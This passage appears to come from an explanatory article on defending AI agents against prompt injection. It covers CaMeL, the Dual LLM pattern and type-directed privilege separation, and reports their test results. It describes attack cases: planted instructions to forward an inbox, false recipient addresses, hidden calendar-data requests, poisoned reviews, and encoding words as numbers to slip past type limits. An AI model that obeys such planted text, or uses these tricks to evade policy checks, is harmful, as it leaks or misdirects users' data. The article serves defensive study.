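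2. It fetches George's message and records that the text came from outside.
3. It gives the message to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with a record of its source, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. Before it sends the email, it runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that examines the address, the notes and the records attached to them, and either allows or denies the call.

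Suppose the message contains an instruction to forward Emma's whole inbox to an attacker. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that forwards an inbox. The Dual LLM pattern would also stop this attack.

A more careful attacker could plant a sentence that gives a false address for George. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, so the program reaches its last line with the wrong recipient. The Dual LLM pattern has no defense against this. In CaMeL, the policy check fails because the recipient isn't a permitted reader of the notes. The interpreter can then block the email or ask Emma to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

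The program works much like one of Ko's policies, since it specifies in advance which operations may happen. Ko could write his policies by hand because rdist always does the same job. An agent's job changes with each request, so CaMeL has a model write the program, and people write only the policies for the tools. The attached records also help with a problem Ko couldn't solve, because they show what data an action involves as well as the action itself.

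### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Published results disagree about how much CaMeL interferes with an agent's work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that in AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was far more secure than defenses that mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request or restrict the available tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

*The Devil is in the Context* found a much lower completion rate for CaMeL. A selection of AgentDojo's original attacks all failed against the recent model tested, even without a defense, so the researchers generated new ones. CaMeL reduced the success rate of these attacks from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, the lowest of any defense tested, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. With another defense, PromptArmor, 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks.

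If the test had 40 cases, as its percentages suggest, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 11 and 36 completed tasks is too large for chance to explain.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. Better models should make fewer mistakes in the program, but they still can't use information that CaMeL hides from them when they plan. The paper also extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, where an injection stored in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify the program before it runs, whereas CaMeL itself applies a policy only when the program reaches a tool call, after the earlier steps have already run.

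Willison points out that designs like CaMeL help application developers but not their users. Emma can't add CaMeL to an assistant that another company built.

### Numbers and fixed choices in place of text

Some tasks require the privileged model to have information from the untrusted text. An agent that arranges a meeting by email, for example, needs to find out when the other person is free. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on such information, but only as whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

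In their scheduling agent, the list consists of time slots. If a reply suggests Friday at 3 p.m. and also asks for a copy of the user's calendar, the privileged model receives only "Friday 15:00", because no time slot can express the request for the calendar. The quarantined model can return several values at once, but the developer has to limit how many, or an attacker could spell out words in numbers. With 1 for A and 26 for Z, the list 9, 7, 14, 15, 18, 5 spells "ignore".

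The researchers, including David Wagner of the mimicry study, built three agents, each with and without this defense. The scheduling agent's test used 100 pairs of simulated people, and the attacker answered each email by asking for the user's calendar data. The shopping agent had 500 purchases to make, and the attacker used a product review to warn falsely that the product was illegal. The third agent repaired 180 real software bugs, and the attack was an instruction in the bug report to create an unrelated file.

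| Agent | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, with defense | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug repair (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The argument that Jacob and colleagues' agents are secure is based on their design, in which the privileged model never receives any text that the attacker wrote. They measured the attack success rate to confirm that the agents worked as intended. For a filter, a perfect score against one fixed attack per agent would be weak evidence that it was secure.

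The defense did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks because the agent needed only a few numbers or time slots. In bug repair, it reduced successful repairs from about 123 to 81. The privileged model received the type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers, but not the user's description of the problem. Even choosing this information took considerable testing, and a developer would have to choose again for each kind of task.

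### Harm that breaks no rule

A data type restricts the form of a value, but the value can still be false. For example, a false bug report can direct the agent to the wrong file. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores how strongly each review supports the product, from 0 to 10, and the agent uses the median. If five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 and an attacker turns one of the 9s into a 0, the median is still 8. But an attacker who writes most of the reviews can choose the result, and the customer may then buy the wrong product. Jacob and colleagues don't count this kind of deception as prompt injection.

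CaMeL's records have a similar limit, because they show where a value came from but not whether it is correct. A policy that rejects account numbers from outside documents would also prevent payment of the bill that MELON blocked, but a policy that accepts them would let an altered bill redirect the payment.

Rules about tools, like action monitors, don't cover what the assistant tells the user. A sentence planted in Emma's calendar could still make the quarantined model return a false summary of her appointments.

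Hostile text can also remain in storage. The scheduling agent copies the meeting's description into the user's calendar without showing it to the privileged model. This protects the scheduling agent, but the description could contain an injection that affects the next assistant to read the calendar.

These designs have the most trouble with tasks where the user wants the agent to follow outside instructions, such as the web page's to-do list in the MELON tests. The privileged model can't plan the work without knowing what is on the list. A developer could let the quarantined model choose from a fixed set of actions, but anyone who can edit the page would then decide which of those actions the agent performs. Separating instructions from data doesn't help when the data is supposed to serve as instructions. David C suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not be a good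 use for a language model.
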